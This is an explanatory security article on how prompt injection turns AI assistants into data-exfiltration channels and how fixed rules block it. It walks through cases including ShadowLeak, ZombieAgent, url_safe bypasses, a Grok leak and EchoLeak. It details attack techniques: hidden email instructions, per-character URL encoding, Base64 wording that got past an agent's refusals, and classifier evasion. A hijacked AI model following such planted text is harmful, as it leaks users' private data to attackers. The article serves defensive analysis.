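# Blocking data theft by prompt injection with fixed rules on AI output and network access

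## How a hijacked assistant sends data out, and what can block it

AI assistants built on large language models read email, search company files, open web pages and run code for their users. Strangers wrote much of what they read. A language model receives the user's request and the strangers' text as a single input, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from content. An attacker who gets text in front of an assistant can therefore try to make it hand over the user's private data. Vendors train and instruct their models to resist, with partial success. They also limit the surrounding software with simple rules about which images a chat window may load, which web addresses an assistant may open and which machines a program may contact, so that even a hijacked model cannot send the data out.

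In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types into the assistant; the victim's own request brings in the hostile text. Microsoft (2025) notes that the technique needs no special file format and works even in a plain text file. White text on a white background can hide the instructions from people. The company says the technique is among the most common in the AI vulnerability reports it receives, and one of the most widely reported results is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it.

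### One email, followed to the end

Suppose Maria, who works for a small architecture firm, uses an AI assistant in a browser tab and has given it access to her mailbox. An attacker sends her an email that looks like a newsletter about building regulations. The attacker has added instructions for the assistant below the last paragraph, in white text on a white background. They direct it to find the code for the firm's alarm system and end its next answer with an image whose web address ends in that code. Maria does not see the instructions, and she may never open the email.

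The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. Software on the vendor's servers collects the messages and puts their full text, including the hidden lines, in the model's input with her request. If the injection works, the model finds the alarm code in an older message (say 739114), writes an ordinary summary, and adds an image at the end in markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A markdown image consists of a caption and a web address, and the chat window displays the picture by requesting it from that address. Here the address contains the name of the attacker's machine, `log.attacker.example`, followed by a file name and the alarm code, written as `?c=739114`.

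No outsider has the code until the chat page converts the notation into an image and Maria's browser requests it, as it would any other image, from the server named in the address. The request includes everything after the server's name, because a server needs those characters to find the right image. The attacker's server returns a transparent image one pixel wide, so Maria sees only a correct summary. The server also logs the time, the network address of Maria's connection and the full request, including 739114. Websites commonly log requested addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the attacker needs no special equipment.

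The data left in the request for the image, so the server's reply hardly mattered. Fetching an image sends its address to whoever runs the server, and whoever writes the address can include data in it. An exfiltration channel is any action of a system that lets an outsider observe data. Maria's case is a zero-click attack because she took no action on the hostile material. If she had needed to click a link, it would have been a one-click attack. The image version is old by the standards of the field. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting it to OpenAI in early 2023.

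Only the model's judgement failed in this story. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a confused deputy problem, an older term for cases where a less privileged party steers a program into misusing its legitimate authority. Here, the attacker could not read Maria's mail but steered her assistant, which could.

### Which machine sends the request

A hijacked assistant can send data out through several channels, including images. Sorting these channels by which machine makes the outside connection is useful because a control can stop only the traffic that passes through it.

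| Channel | Machine that contacts the outside | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser | Display the answer |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser | Click |
| Link preview in a messaging program | The messaging company's server, the sender's device or the receiver's device | Nothing |
| Web page the assistant fetches | Usually the vendor's server; the user's computer if the assistant runs there | Nothing |
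| Code the assistant runs | The sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to files and network), in the vendor's cloud or on the user's computer | Nothing |
| Domain-name lookup | A name server that answers for the sandbox | Nothing |
| File, post or message the assistant writes | The service that stores, publishes or delivers it | Nothing, or open the message |

A link preview is the title and picture that a messaging program fetches automatically when a link appears in a conversation. Some machine has to open the link to make the preview, and Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) tested which machine did so in different apps. In iMessage and WhatsApp, it was the sender's device. In Slack, Discord and Zoom, it was a company server. In two other apps, the receiver's phone opened every incoming link before its owner touched it. These products may have changed since, but the possible arrangements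 are the same. They matter when an AI agent is in the chat. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click, so a link leaks any stolen data in its address as soon as the agent posts it, even if the user never clicks. If the messaging company's server makes the preview, the AI vendor's chat page plays no part in the request and cannot block it.

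Domain-name lookups can also carry data out. Before a computer can contact a machine by name, it has to turn the name into a numerical address by querying a resolver, a server that passes the query along until it reaches the name server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that name server and record each name that arrives. A program that looks up `739114.attacker.example` therefore delivers the alarm code to the attacker, even if a firewall forbids every connection to the attacker's machines. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated this against the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. Direct internet access from that environment did not work, but lookups did until OpenAI completed a fix on February 20, 2026.

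An assistant can also leak data through what it writes. It can email the data to the attacker or post it publicly. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists public GitHub issues and code snippets among the places where attackers have left stolen data to collect. The leak may also happen later, through another program. Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a May 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, and opening a message triggered requests for those images. Microsoft also mentions covert channels, in which an observer learns a single bit from whether the assistant called a particular tool.

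### Controls on what the browser loads

The bluntest control is to display no outside images. Google's Gemini works this way. According to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx, a filter on the model's output, called a sanitizer, identifies external image addresses and does not render them. Maria would see her summary without the picture, and the attacker's log would stay empty. The filter has to recognise every way of embedding an image, and users lose pictures they might have wanted.

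An image proxy is a server that fetches images for the browser, so the app can still show pictures while the browser contacts only the proxy. GitHub, the code-hosting site, runs a well-known one. According to GitHub's *camo* documentation, the site rewrites image addresses when it renders markdown and authenticates the new addresses with a shared key. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* (2014) gives privacy as the purpose, since the outside server no longer receives details of the reader's browser. GitLab, a rival service, makes the same point about the reader's network address. This doesn't give Maria the protection she needs, because the proxy still has to request the picture from its original address, and if that address contains the alarm code, the attacker gets it. A proxy helps against exfiltration only if it also refuses some addresses, though it does give the vendor a place to put such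 a rule.

A content security policy, or CSP, moves the restriction into the browser. It is a header, a line of text that a web server sends along with a page, and it lists the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other resources for that page. Without such a policy, according to web.dev's *Content security policy*, the browser loads them from any origin. A short header for Maria's chat page might be:

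```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' images.example.com
```

This policy allows the browser to load resources only from the site that served the page, except that images may also come from `images.example.com`. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) requires the browser to check the address before it sends a request. If the assistant's answer contains an image hosted at `log.attacker.example`, the browser compares that address with the `img-src` list, finds no match and does not send the request.

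The policy needs `default-src` because certain requests, such as prefetching (loading something in advance), have no directive of their own. W3C warns that a policy without a default cannot mitigate exfiltration. A strict default doesn't help if the image line ends in an asterisk, which allows any domain, because the policy is only as strict as the loosest list in the header. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft added a CSP to Bing Chat in May 2023 to stop image loading in general.

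### Requests that never touch the browser

A CSP restricts only the browser displaying a page. Suppose the hidden lines in Maria's email had told the assistant to open a web page whose address ends in the alarm code, instead of displaying a picture. The model would call its browsing tool, a program in the vendor's data centre would send the request, and the code would end up in the same log. The chat page's CSP could not block that request, because Maria's browser would not be the one sending it. Her browser would only receive the finished summary afterwards, from a site that the policy permits.

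Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) documents a real case involving ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and can read a connected mailbox. An email with hidden instructions made the agent send personal details from the inbox to an outside server. The request came from OpenAI's infrastructure, so the employer's web filters and lists of permitted addresses had no traffic to inspect. OpenAI limited image addresses to a set of trusted domains, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open itself. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. Only OpenAI could have fixed it, because it controls the machine that sent the request.

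### Rules about where a request may go

An allowlist is a list of permitted domains or addresses, and requests to any others are blocked. A Content Security Policy (CSP) contains one, and a vendor can also apply one in the browsing tool or at the border of its network. In each case, the allowlist prevents data theft only if attackers can't get at data sent to a permitted domain.

Redirects can break that assumption. A redirect is a reply from one web address that sends the visitor to another, and many respectable sites have addresses that forward to a destination the sender chooses. If the check covers only the first domain, the request passes, and the program then follows the redirect to the attacker's server with the data in the second address. OpenAI cites this as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Under a CSP, the browser repeats the check at the new destination and blocks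 an unlisted domain. After a redirect, however, it ignores the path in a list entry, so an entry meant to admit one folder of a site admits the rest of that site too.

A permitted server may also make the onward request itself. Many services fetch URLs for their users, for example to generate a preview or resize an image. The browser contacts the permitted domain, the check passes, and the server then sends a second request that no browser policy covers. Making someone else's server send a request the attacker chose is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Attackers typically use it to reach internal machines that refuse outside connections, but they can also use it to send data out through a trusted server. McHugh records that a Microsoft Teams preview service did this in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Lan and colleagues see the whole agent as a new kind of SSRF target, which attackers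 can steer with ordinary sentences and without knowing any request format. Sometimes attackers don't need SSRF, because the permitted domain lets anyone open an account and read what arrives there.

Exact-address checks are narrower. OpenAI compares the complete address with an index of public URLs that a crawler has seen on the open web, compiled without access to users' data. An address ending in `?c=739114` is new when the model writes it, so the index should not contain it, and the assistant does not load it automatically. Similarly, according to Willison, Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude opens only addresses that the user typed or that the companion search tool returned.

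Until July 2026, Claude's tool also accepted links found on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that offered one link per letter and got the assistant to spell out its user's name by following the links for its letters in order. Each choice among the 26 links conveyed one letter, or about 4.7 bits, even though the model wrote none of the addresses itself. The rule assumed that an address written by someone else could not convey the user's data, but a sequence of such addresses can. Anthropic removed the permission to follow such links.

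When an address fails OpenAI's check, the software either directs the agent to another site or asks for click confirmation, warning the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The warning always appears, but what happens next depends on a user who may be in a hurry. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings train people to click through them. A confirmation is more useful when it shows the data about to be sent. Check Point Research reproduces one from ChatGPT that shows both the destination and the data. In Outlook, Microsoft says, Copilot may draft an email but the user has to approve and send it.

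Agents that run code need more than rules inside a single tool, because code can open its own connections. Egress limits, which restrict where network traffic leaving a system may go, are enforced at the edge of the sandbox and apply to every program inside it, whichever commands the model wrote. The hard part is covering every route out. In ChatGPT's code environment, the limit blocked ordinary connections but left one supporting service running, which allowed the lookups.

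### Rules about what the data is

Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks the data rather than the destination. It looks for sensitive content, such as card numbers or text from a confidential file, and blocks its use or transfer. It can do this before the model reads anything. For example, Microsoft lets organisations put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on documents and emails, and stop Copilot from summarising files with those labels. If Maria's firm had kept the alarm code in a labelled file and the rule had worked, the model would not have had the code and could not have leaked it.

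DLP is harder at the exit because it must recognise the secret in any form. A model can rewrite 739114 in words, in another alphabet or in a standard encoding, and *The Framing Gap* (2026) argues that an attacker can get past a guard that reads content by encoding it. Lan and colleagues got past simple DLP by splitting a secret across several requests, none of which looked suspicious alone. A destination allowlist avoids this problem because its decision doesn't depend on what the payload contains. *The Framing Gap* acknowledges that some tasks need open destinations, and that an allowlist makes the assistant less useful for those tasks.

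### What a fixed rule guarantees

Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely, and deterministic if its design guarantees that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. The `img-src` check is deterministic because ordinary software compares a domain with a list, and nothing in Maria's email can alter the result. A classifier that scores emails for suspicious instructions is probabilistic, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until one version passes. Willison, who counts the ability to send data out as one of three conditions for this kind of theft, says "99% is a failing grade" in security because attackers look for the remaining one per cent.

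A fixed rule is guaranteed only to be enforced as written. If an allowlist includes an unsafe domain, the software will let data through to that domain every time. Click confirmation and data loss prevention (DLP) on outbound traffic are less clearly fixed rules than the other controls. Software enforces both, but with click confirmation the user makes the decision, and DLP works only if it recognises the data.

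None of these controls fixes the model itself. Even if they had blocked every way to send data out, the newsletter could still have made Maria's assistant report that a supplier had changed its bank account. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes using a planted document to make a browser agent name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and recommend a company that does not exist. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that were meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. Such manipulation can result in bad advice about health or money even when no private data leaves.

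A rule about outside addresses also doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from taking harmful actions within the area it is permitted to use. If it can send mail inside Maria's firm, it can send her colleagues a phishing link from her real account, and the message will pass the usual checks for forged senders. It can also delete any files it has permission to delete.

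## ChatGPT: from open image loading to a list of public addresses

In April 2023, ChatGPT's web page loaded images from any address the model wrote. Under a rule OpenAI published in January 2026, software must find an address in a record of the public web before an agent may open it automatically. Between those dates, OpenAI tried several narrower rules. Researchers bypassed them, in one case on the day the rule appeared, by exploiting mistaken assumptions about what information an address can carry and who can read it.

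### The image leak of 2023

Rehberger first reported the leak to OpenAI on April 9, 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, OpenAI's decision was "won't fix". The method was public within days. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes a variant by Roman Samoilenko that did not need a hostile email. Samoilenko's website intercepted the browser's copy command and added instructions for the model to the text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted that text into ChatGPT, the model sent chat data out in the address of a one-pixel image.

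Bing Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine, had the same flaw, which Rehberger reported to Microsoft on April 8. Bing Chat could read the web page its user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a test in which hostile text on such a page took over the assistant at once and made it add an image two turns later. The image's address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, along with any passwords on the page. Anyone who could post a comment or buy an advertisement on the page could have planted the text.

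Microsoft told Rehberger on June 15, 2023 that it had fixed the flaw, though Embrace The Red later dated the change to May. His old attacks no longer worked. Bing Chat now had a content security policy that allowed images from only four addresses, `th.bing.com`, `www.bing.com`, `edgeservices.bing.com` and `r.bing.com`, so it could still display images it created for users. Rehberger could read this policy in his browser, but he acknowledged that Microsoft might have made other changes he couldn't see.

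Rehberger's tally for September 2023, in Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*, lists the flaw as fixed in Anthropic's Claude, Discord, Microsoft's Azure AI and Google's Vertex AI. Google had also fixed it in Bard by November. ChatGPT was the only product on the list still marked "won't fix".

### The url_safe check

In December 2023, OpenAI began checking image addresses before ChatGPT loaded the images. Rehberger found the change the morning after he had demonstrated the theft live on a consenting volunteer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how the check worked. When an answer contained an image, the chat page first sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe. If the service returned "unsafe", the page did not request the image. In Rehberger's test, the service rejected an image address that contained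 an email address.

Each app had to call url_safe itself. The web page did, but the iPhone app at the time did not, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers to protect every app at once. OpenAI did not extend url_safe to its iPhone and Mac apps until September 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that Rehberger had by then demonstrated through this gap. Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made the Mac app leak everything the user typed and every answer, in later conversations too.

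Nobody outside OpenAI knew how url_safe worked. Rehberger tried one image address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed. He could not tell why the service accepted `a.png` and refused `d.png` on the same site. Those nine were enough to send the word "hi" to his server as two requests. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and expected attackers to hide data in subdomains or filenames.

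The security company Imperva later worked out much of url_safe's logic by querying the service directly. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, url_safe accepted an address if it appeared in text the user had supplied, including custom instructions (preferences that a user saves for all conversations). This makes some sense, because nobody can have written a secret into an address that was already in the conversation before the model looked for the secret.

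An attacker who can plant text in the conversation can get round this by planting many addresses, one for each character. The model then spells out a password by loading images from the matching addresses in order. Imperva also found a shorter way, because url_safe accepted any address that appeared in the conversation, even as part of a longer one. If a planted address ends in the whole alphabet, the model can cut it off after any letter and the result still appears in the conversation, so one planted line provides dozens of usable addresses. Comparing complete addresses would have rejected all the shortened ones.

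The service also accepted bare domain names that nobody had mentioned, so an attacker could register one domain per character for a dollar or two each. Imperva still thought the check was worthwhile because it made stealing large amounts of data undetected much harder.

### Trusted domains with readable logs

url_safe accepted some domains regardless of the path or data attached. Rehberger presented the consequences at Black Hat Europe in 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* lists what an attacker needs: a site that url_safe accepts, a way to send data to that site in an ordinary page request, and a way to see what arrived.

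OpenAI's check treated GitHub as safe, and Rehberger used the site to send commands to hijacked copies of ChatGPT. The assistant stored a counter in its memory and fetched the next in a series of numbered GitHub issues, each with new instructions. He could not use GitHub to receive data because only Microsoft, its owner, could read the server logs. But the check also treated Microsoft's cloud storage domain, `blob.core.windows.net`, as safe, even though anyone can open a storage account there and read its log. Rehberger made ChatGPT request an address under his own account, with the stolen data attached, and read the data in the log.

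Tenable, another security company, found a different way to use a trusted domain to get past the check. The service always accepted `bing.com`, and Bing's search results use links that start on that domain and redirect to the listed site. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes how its researchers got their own sites into Bing's index and used these links as image addresses. The service accepted the links because of their Bing domain, and the images loaded from Tenable's sites. Tenable reported the flaw on December 10, 2024, asked for updates five times between January and March 2025, and published while the flaw was still open.

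Rehberger had reported his own bypasses in early October 2024, and some still worked when he returned to them in 2025. By then, ChatGPT had begun to include material from recent conversations in the model's input, so a hostile document opened in one chat could leak what the user had said in others. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* names `windows.net` and `apache.org` as accepted domains whose logs he could inspect. He asked OpenAI to publish the list of safe domains and to let business customers set their own.

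He also noticed that the browser no longer visibly called url_safe. OpenAI was evidently reworking the check, and Embrace The Red reports that further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* says that OpenAI improved the check after an April 2025 report.

### ShadowLeak and the browsing tool

The work on url_safe concerned what the chat page displayed. ShadowLeak went through the Deep Research agent's browsing tool on OpenAI's servers instead.

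The tool had some protection. Radware's first emails asked the agent to send personal details to an outside address, and the agent refused. Later versions presented the request as a company procedure. The agent accepted the task but treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware then changed the email to name the browsing tool, blame any failure on the network connection, and tell the agent to keep trying. This sometimes worked because the restrictions were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Even then, the agent often left the personal details out of the address. Finally, Radware had the email tell the model to encode the details first in Base64, a standard and easily reversed encoding, claiming this was for security. The software that handled the request then received only a string of letters and digits.

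Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email with the same wording and reports a 50% success rate in testing. Radware used several variants, which may explain the difference. Even 50% is high for an attack that requires only one email. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of causing at least one leak.

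Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware published its findings on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### ZombieAgent and one address per letter

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the assistant would open an address only as it had received it and refused to add anything, even when explicitly told to. This blocked ShadowLeak, which needed ChatGPT to open an address with the stolen details added to the end.

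Radware's next attack reused a method that Rehberger had tried in 2023 and Imperva had later described. The hostile email contained a complete web address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. The assistant found the private data and opened the matching addresses in order, without altering any of them. OpenAI's fix relied on the mistaken assumption that an address written before the theft cannot reveal the secret, as did the Claude rule that Ayush Paul later broke.

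Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each character position, so the server can restore the order of the characters even if the requests arrive jumbled. A block of *b* characters requires 26 × *b* addresses for letters and 10 × *b* for digits.

Radware also got around a rule about memory. OpenAI did not allow ChatGPT to use its memory in a chat that had already used a connected service such as Gmail, so a hostile email could not plant lasting instructions. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the connected service afterward. Radware put instructions in a file that altered ChatGPT's memory when the user shared it. In later chats, the assistant read its memory, then opened the attacker's email and followed the instructions in it before answering the user. In another version, the assistant sent out email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server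 could email the same attack to those people.

Radware reported this on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware (2026) made the attack public on January 8. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, the fix stopped ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat.

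### The rule of January 28, 2026

OpenAI set out the general rule three weeks later, in a post and a technical paper titled *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Embrace The Red summarises the paper. The two accounts together give this procedure:

```
Input: the complete address that the agent wants to load

1. Did the user enter this address in the chat?
      Yes: load it.
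2. Has OpenAI's crawler recorded this exact address
   on the public web?
      Yes: load it.
3. Otherwise, treat the address as unverified. Either
      a. tell the agent to try another website, or
      b. warn the user, and open it only if the user agrees.
```

The lookup applies whenever an agent is about to load something automatically, such as an article or a picture. OpenAI reasons that an address known to exist independently of any user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

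The protection depends on an exact match. If the software ignored everything after the question mark in an address, Maria's alarm code would be sent with the request. If it accepted partial matches, the shortened addresses that Imperva used against url_safe would work again.

Step 1 is based on Rehberger's understanding that an address in the user's own message counts as safe for the rest of that chat session. This is useful because people often paste links to private or new pages that no crawler has seen. But it relies on users knowing what they are pasting. Samoilenko's 2023 website added text to whatever a visitor copied. If software treats every address in a pasted message as the user's choice, the same trick could get a full set of letter addresses approved even if none of them are in the index.

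OpenAI's post discusses redirects as a weakness of domain lists but does not specify what the agent does when an indexed address forwards it to another one. Exact matching still removes most of the danger. Suppose an indexed page redirects to the attacker's server. The redirecting server receives the agent's request for the page but not Maria's code, so it can't put the code in the next address unless the agent's choice of page has already revealed it. The agent would have to add the code to the first address for the redirect to carry it directly, and that address would then no longer match the index.

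### OpenAI's case against lists of trusted sites

A list of well-known domains would have been simpler, but OpenAI rejects it as a complete solution for two reasons. One is redirects, and Tenable's Bing links are a real example.

OpenAI's other reason is that people visit far more than a few famous sites, so a strict list would set off too many warnings, and people would learn to click through them. The index covers much more of the web than a hand-maintained list, and an obscure article opens without a warning if the crawler has seen it. Microsoft's four-domain policy for Bing Chat avoided this problem because it governed only pictures, but an assistant that has to open web pages for a research report could hardly work with four domains.

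OpenAI's post leaves out another reason to check exact addresses, which the attack through Rehberger's storage account shows. The attack used no redirect and sent the data straight to a domain that url_safe had approved, where the attacker was a customer of the company that owned the domain. Checking each stop of a redirect would not have helped, but an exact-address lookup would have caught the new address with the chat history attached.

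### How much can still leak

The index stops an agent from loading addresses that the model composes during an attack. The agent can still choose among addresses that already exist, and its choice carries information. Rehberger writes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this, and he thinks an attacker could find suitable pages without much difficulty. A larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed addresses, one for each letter and digit.

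Suppose an attacker has *N* pages in the index and can see in the server's log which ones the agent opens. One fetch then reveals at most log₂(*N*) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the attacker also sees the order of the requests, *k* fetches reveal at most *k* × log₂(*N*) bits. A secret with *M* equally likely values therefore takes log(*M*) / log(*N*) fetches, rounded up.

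A six-digit alarm code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits. With ten indexed pages, one for each digit, each fetch reveals 3.3 bits, so the agent needs six fetches to send the code. With 1,000 pages, one for each three-digit group from 000 to 999, it needs only two. If the agent opens page 739 and then page 114, the attacker learns that the code is 739114.

| Attacker's pages in the index | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a 6-digit code | Fetches for a 16-digit card number |
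|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 16 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the attacker has published a page for every possible six-digit code. The address the agent opens then contains the whole code, even though the address is public and a crawler recorded it without using any information about Maria.

Each added page helps the attacker less than the one before. Doubling the number of pages adds only one bit per fetch, so halving the number of fetches requires squaring the number of pages. Long texts are therefore slow to steal. With 37 pages, one for each letter, each digit and the space, an email of 1,000 characters takes 1,000 fetches. Using a page for every pair of characters reduces this to 500 fetches but requires 1,369 indexed pages. A user or a monitoring system has a fair chance of noticing hundreds of requests to one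 site. One or two requests look like ordinary browsing, however, and are enough to steal some valuable secrets. For example, an attacker needs only two pages and one fetch to learn whether Maria's firm has won a contract.

These figures are upper limits because the attacker has to get the pages into the index in advance and the model has to follow the code without mistakes. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude's web tool that has the same limit, except that the attacker's site could generate the links during the attack.

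Rehberger proposes making the method harder by preventing an agent from visiting the same full address more than once in a session. Alternatively, the software could cache each page for a few minutes so that repeat visits don't reach the outside server. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

The effect on a short code is small. With ten pages and the code 739114, the agent opens the pages for 7, 3, 9 and 1, cannot open the page for 1 again, and goes on to 4. The attacker receives 7, 3, 9, 1, 4. An attacker who knows that the code has six digits can infer that one of these occurs twice, which leaves only 15 possible codes. The worst case for the attacker is a code made of three different digits, which leaves 90 candidates out of a million. A thief could still fail if the alarm locks after a few wrong attempts.

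A larger set of pages removes even this uncertainty. The attacker prepares ten pages for each position in the six-digit code, 60 in all. The agent opens the page for "7 in first place", then the page for "3 in second place", and never visits an address twice. Radware had already used this arrangement in ZombieAgent to keep characters in order. With 1,000 pages, one for each three-digit group, the ban on repeats hardly matters, because only one code in a thousand consists of the same group twice.

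A limit on the number of fetches would reduce the leak more directly. In 2023 Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT should display only one image per answer, or a handful at most. With one fetch and 1,000 pages, the attacker learns half of Maria's code and still has 1,000 possibilities for the rest. But an agent doing research has to open many pages, and an attacker could get around a per-domain limit by spreading the prepared addresses over several domains.

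### Where Safe Url applies

OpenAI now calls the mechanism Safe Url. In March 2026 the company said it is meant to detect when information the assistant learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. According to OpenAI, the model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, and Safe Url is for the rest.

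The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. It also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak attacked. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, where the assistant can build and use small programs, have a similar control. The programs run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie, and training cannot prevent every mistake, so the employer also uses software to cap refunds. The comparison fits the address rule well because OpenAI no longer has to decide whether an email is deceptive. It considers that as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

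Rehberger's main practical worry is that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the mechanism or may not use it in a new feature, and the history supports him. The iPhone app lacked url_safe for nine months, the Mac app lacked it until September 2024, and Deep Research could open addresses that the chat page would have refused to load as images. PromptArmor describes another gap, in the website where developers review conversations from their own AI applications. In its example, an application catches a malicious answer and never displays it to the user, but a developer then opens the flagged conversation on OpenAI's platform, which renders the markdown and triggers the image request. Check Point Research found a separate gap, a domain-name leak in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which stayed open until three weeks after OpenAI published the address rule.

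Some outside evidence suggests that stealing data from the finished product is harder than stealing it from the model alone. *The Framing Gap* reports attacks that succeeded up to 100% of the time against a model reached through OpenAI's API. In ChatGPT itself, none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret. The experimenters could not see inside the product and do not attribute the result to any one defence, so it is unclear whether Safe Url was responsible. Forty-eight trials are also too few to rule out occasional leaks. If the trials were independent, a true success rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with the result.

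### Grok in August 2026

Grok, xAI's assistant, was still vulnerable to the older kind of attack in the summer of 2026. *Grok chat history leak* (2026), published by the security company Adversa AI on August 20, describes a method that worked when a user asked Grok to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted by running code and then followed. The instructions made Grok open an address on the attacker's server with the user's data attached. Adversa AI notes that no egress control blocked the request.

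The address contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation, according to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*. Adversa AI refers instead to full chat histories. Gridinsoft stresses that this was a controlled demonstration, not a known mass theft. Cyber Security News adds that the data was in the part of the address after the question mark and that Grok neither showed a warning nor asked for confirmation.

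Encryption hid the instructions from filters that scan text for attacks, but it would not have affected an address lookup, which does not examine the instructions. Grok composed the address during the attack from one user's data, so a crawler could not have recorded it beforehand. OpenAI's rule would therefore have required the agent to go elsewhere or ask the user. The attacker could have used prepared pages instead, but at one page per character, 500 characters of prompts would have taken about 500 fetches, whereas Grok sent everything in a single request.

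xAI had known about leaks of this general kind for some time. In Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Rehberger recounts telling the company in 2024 that a hijacked Grok could send out a user's messages and network address. Three volunteers reproduced the leak at the first attempt. xAI answered that it had no practical impact and closed the ticket. Adversa AI reported its own attack on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not reply to further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, eleven weeks after the first report.

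## EchoLeak: an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had three defences against the kind of email Maria received. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed external links and images from answers, and a content security policy (CSP) limited where the browser could load images from. Researchers at Aim Security got past all three with one email and called the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they did it.

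Before it answers a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can query Copilot, but it may retrieve an email that an outsider sent to an employee. The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

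### An email addressed to a person

The classifier was meant to stop hostile text before it reached the model. Aim's email passed because it was worded as instructions to the employee who received it and mentioned neither AI nor Copilot. Such a classifier works only if injected instructions look different from ordinary office mail, which is also full of instructions. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce. Microsoft says that detecting injections with a hard guarantee is an open research problem.

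Copilot also had to retrieve the email. Ravia assumes that it uses a common kind of search, which converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the passages closest to the question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long one with sections on staff onboarding, personnel questions, leave and other subjects, and repeated the instructions in each section. If the search splits long messages into pieces, each piece can match a different question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

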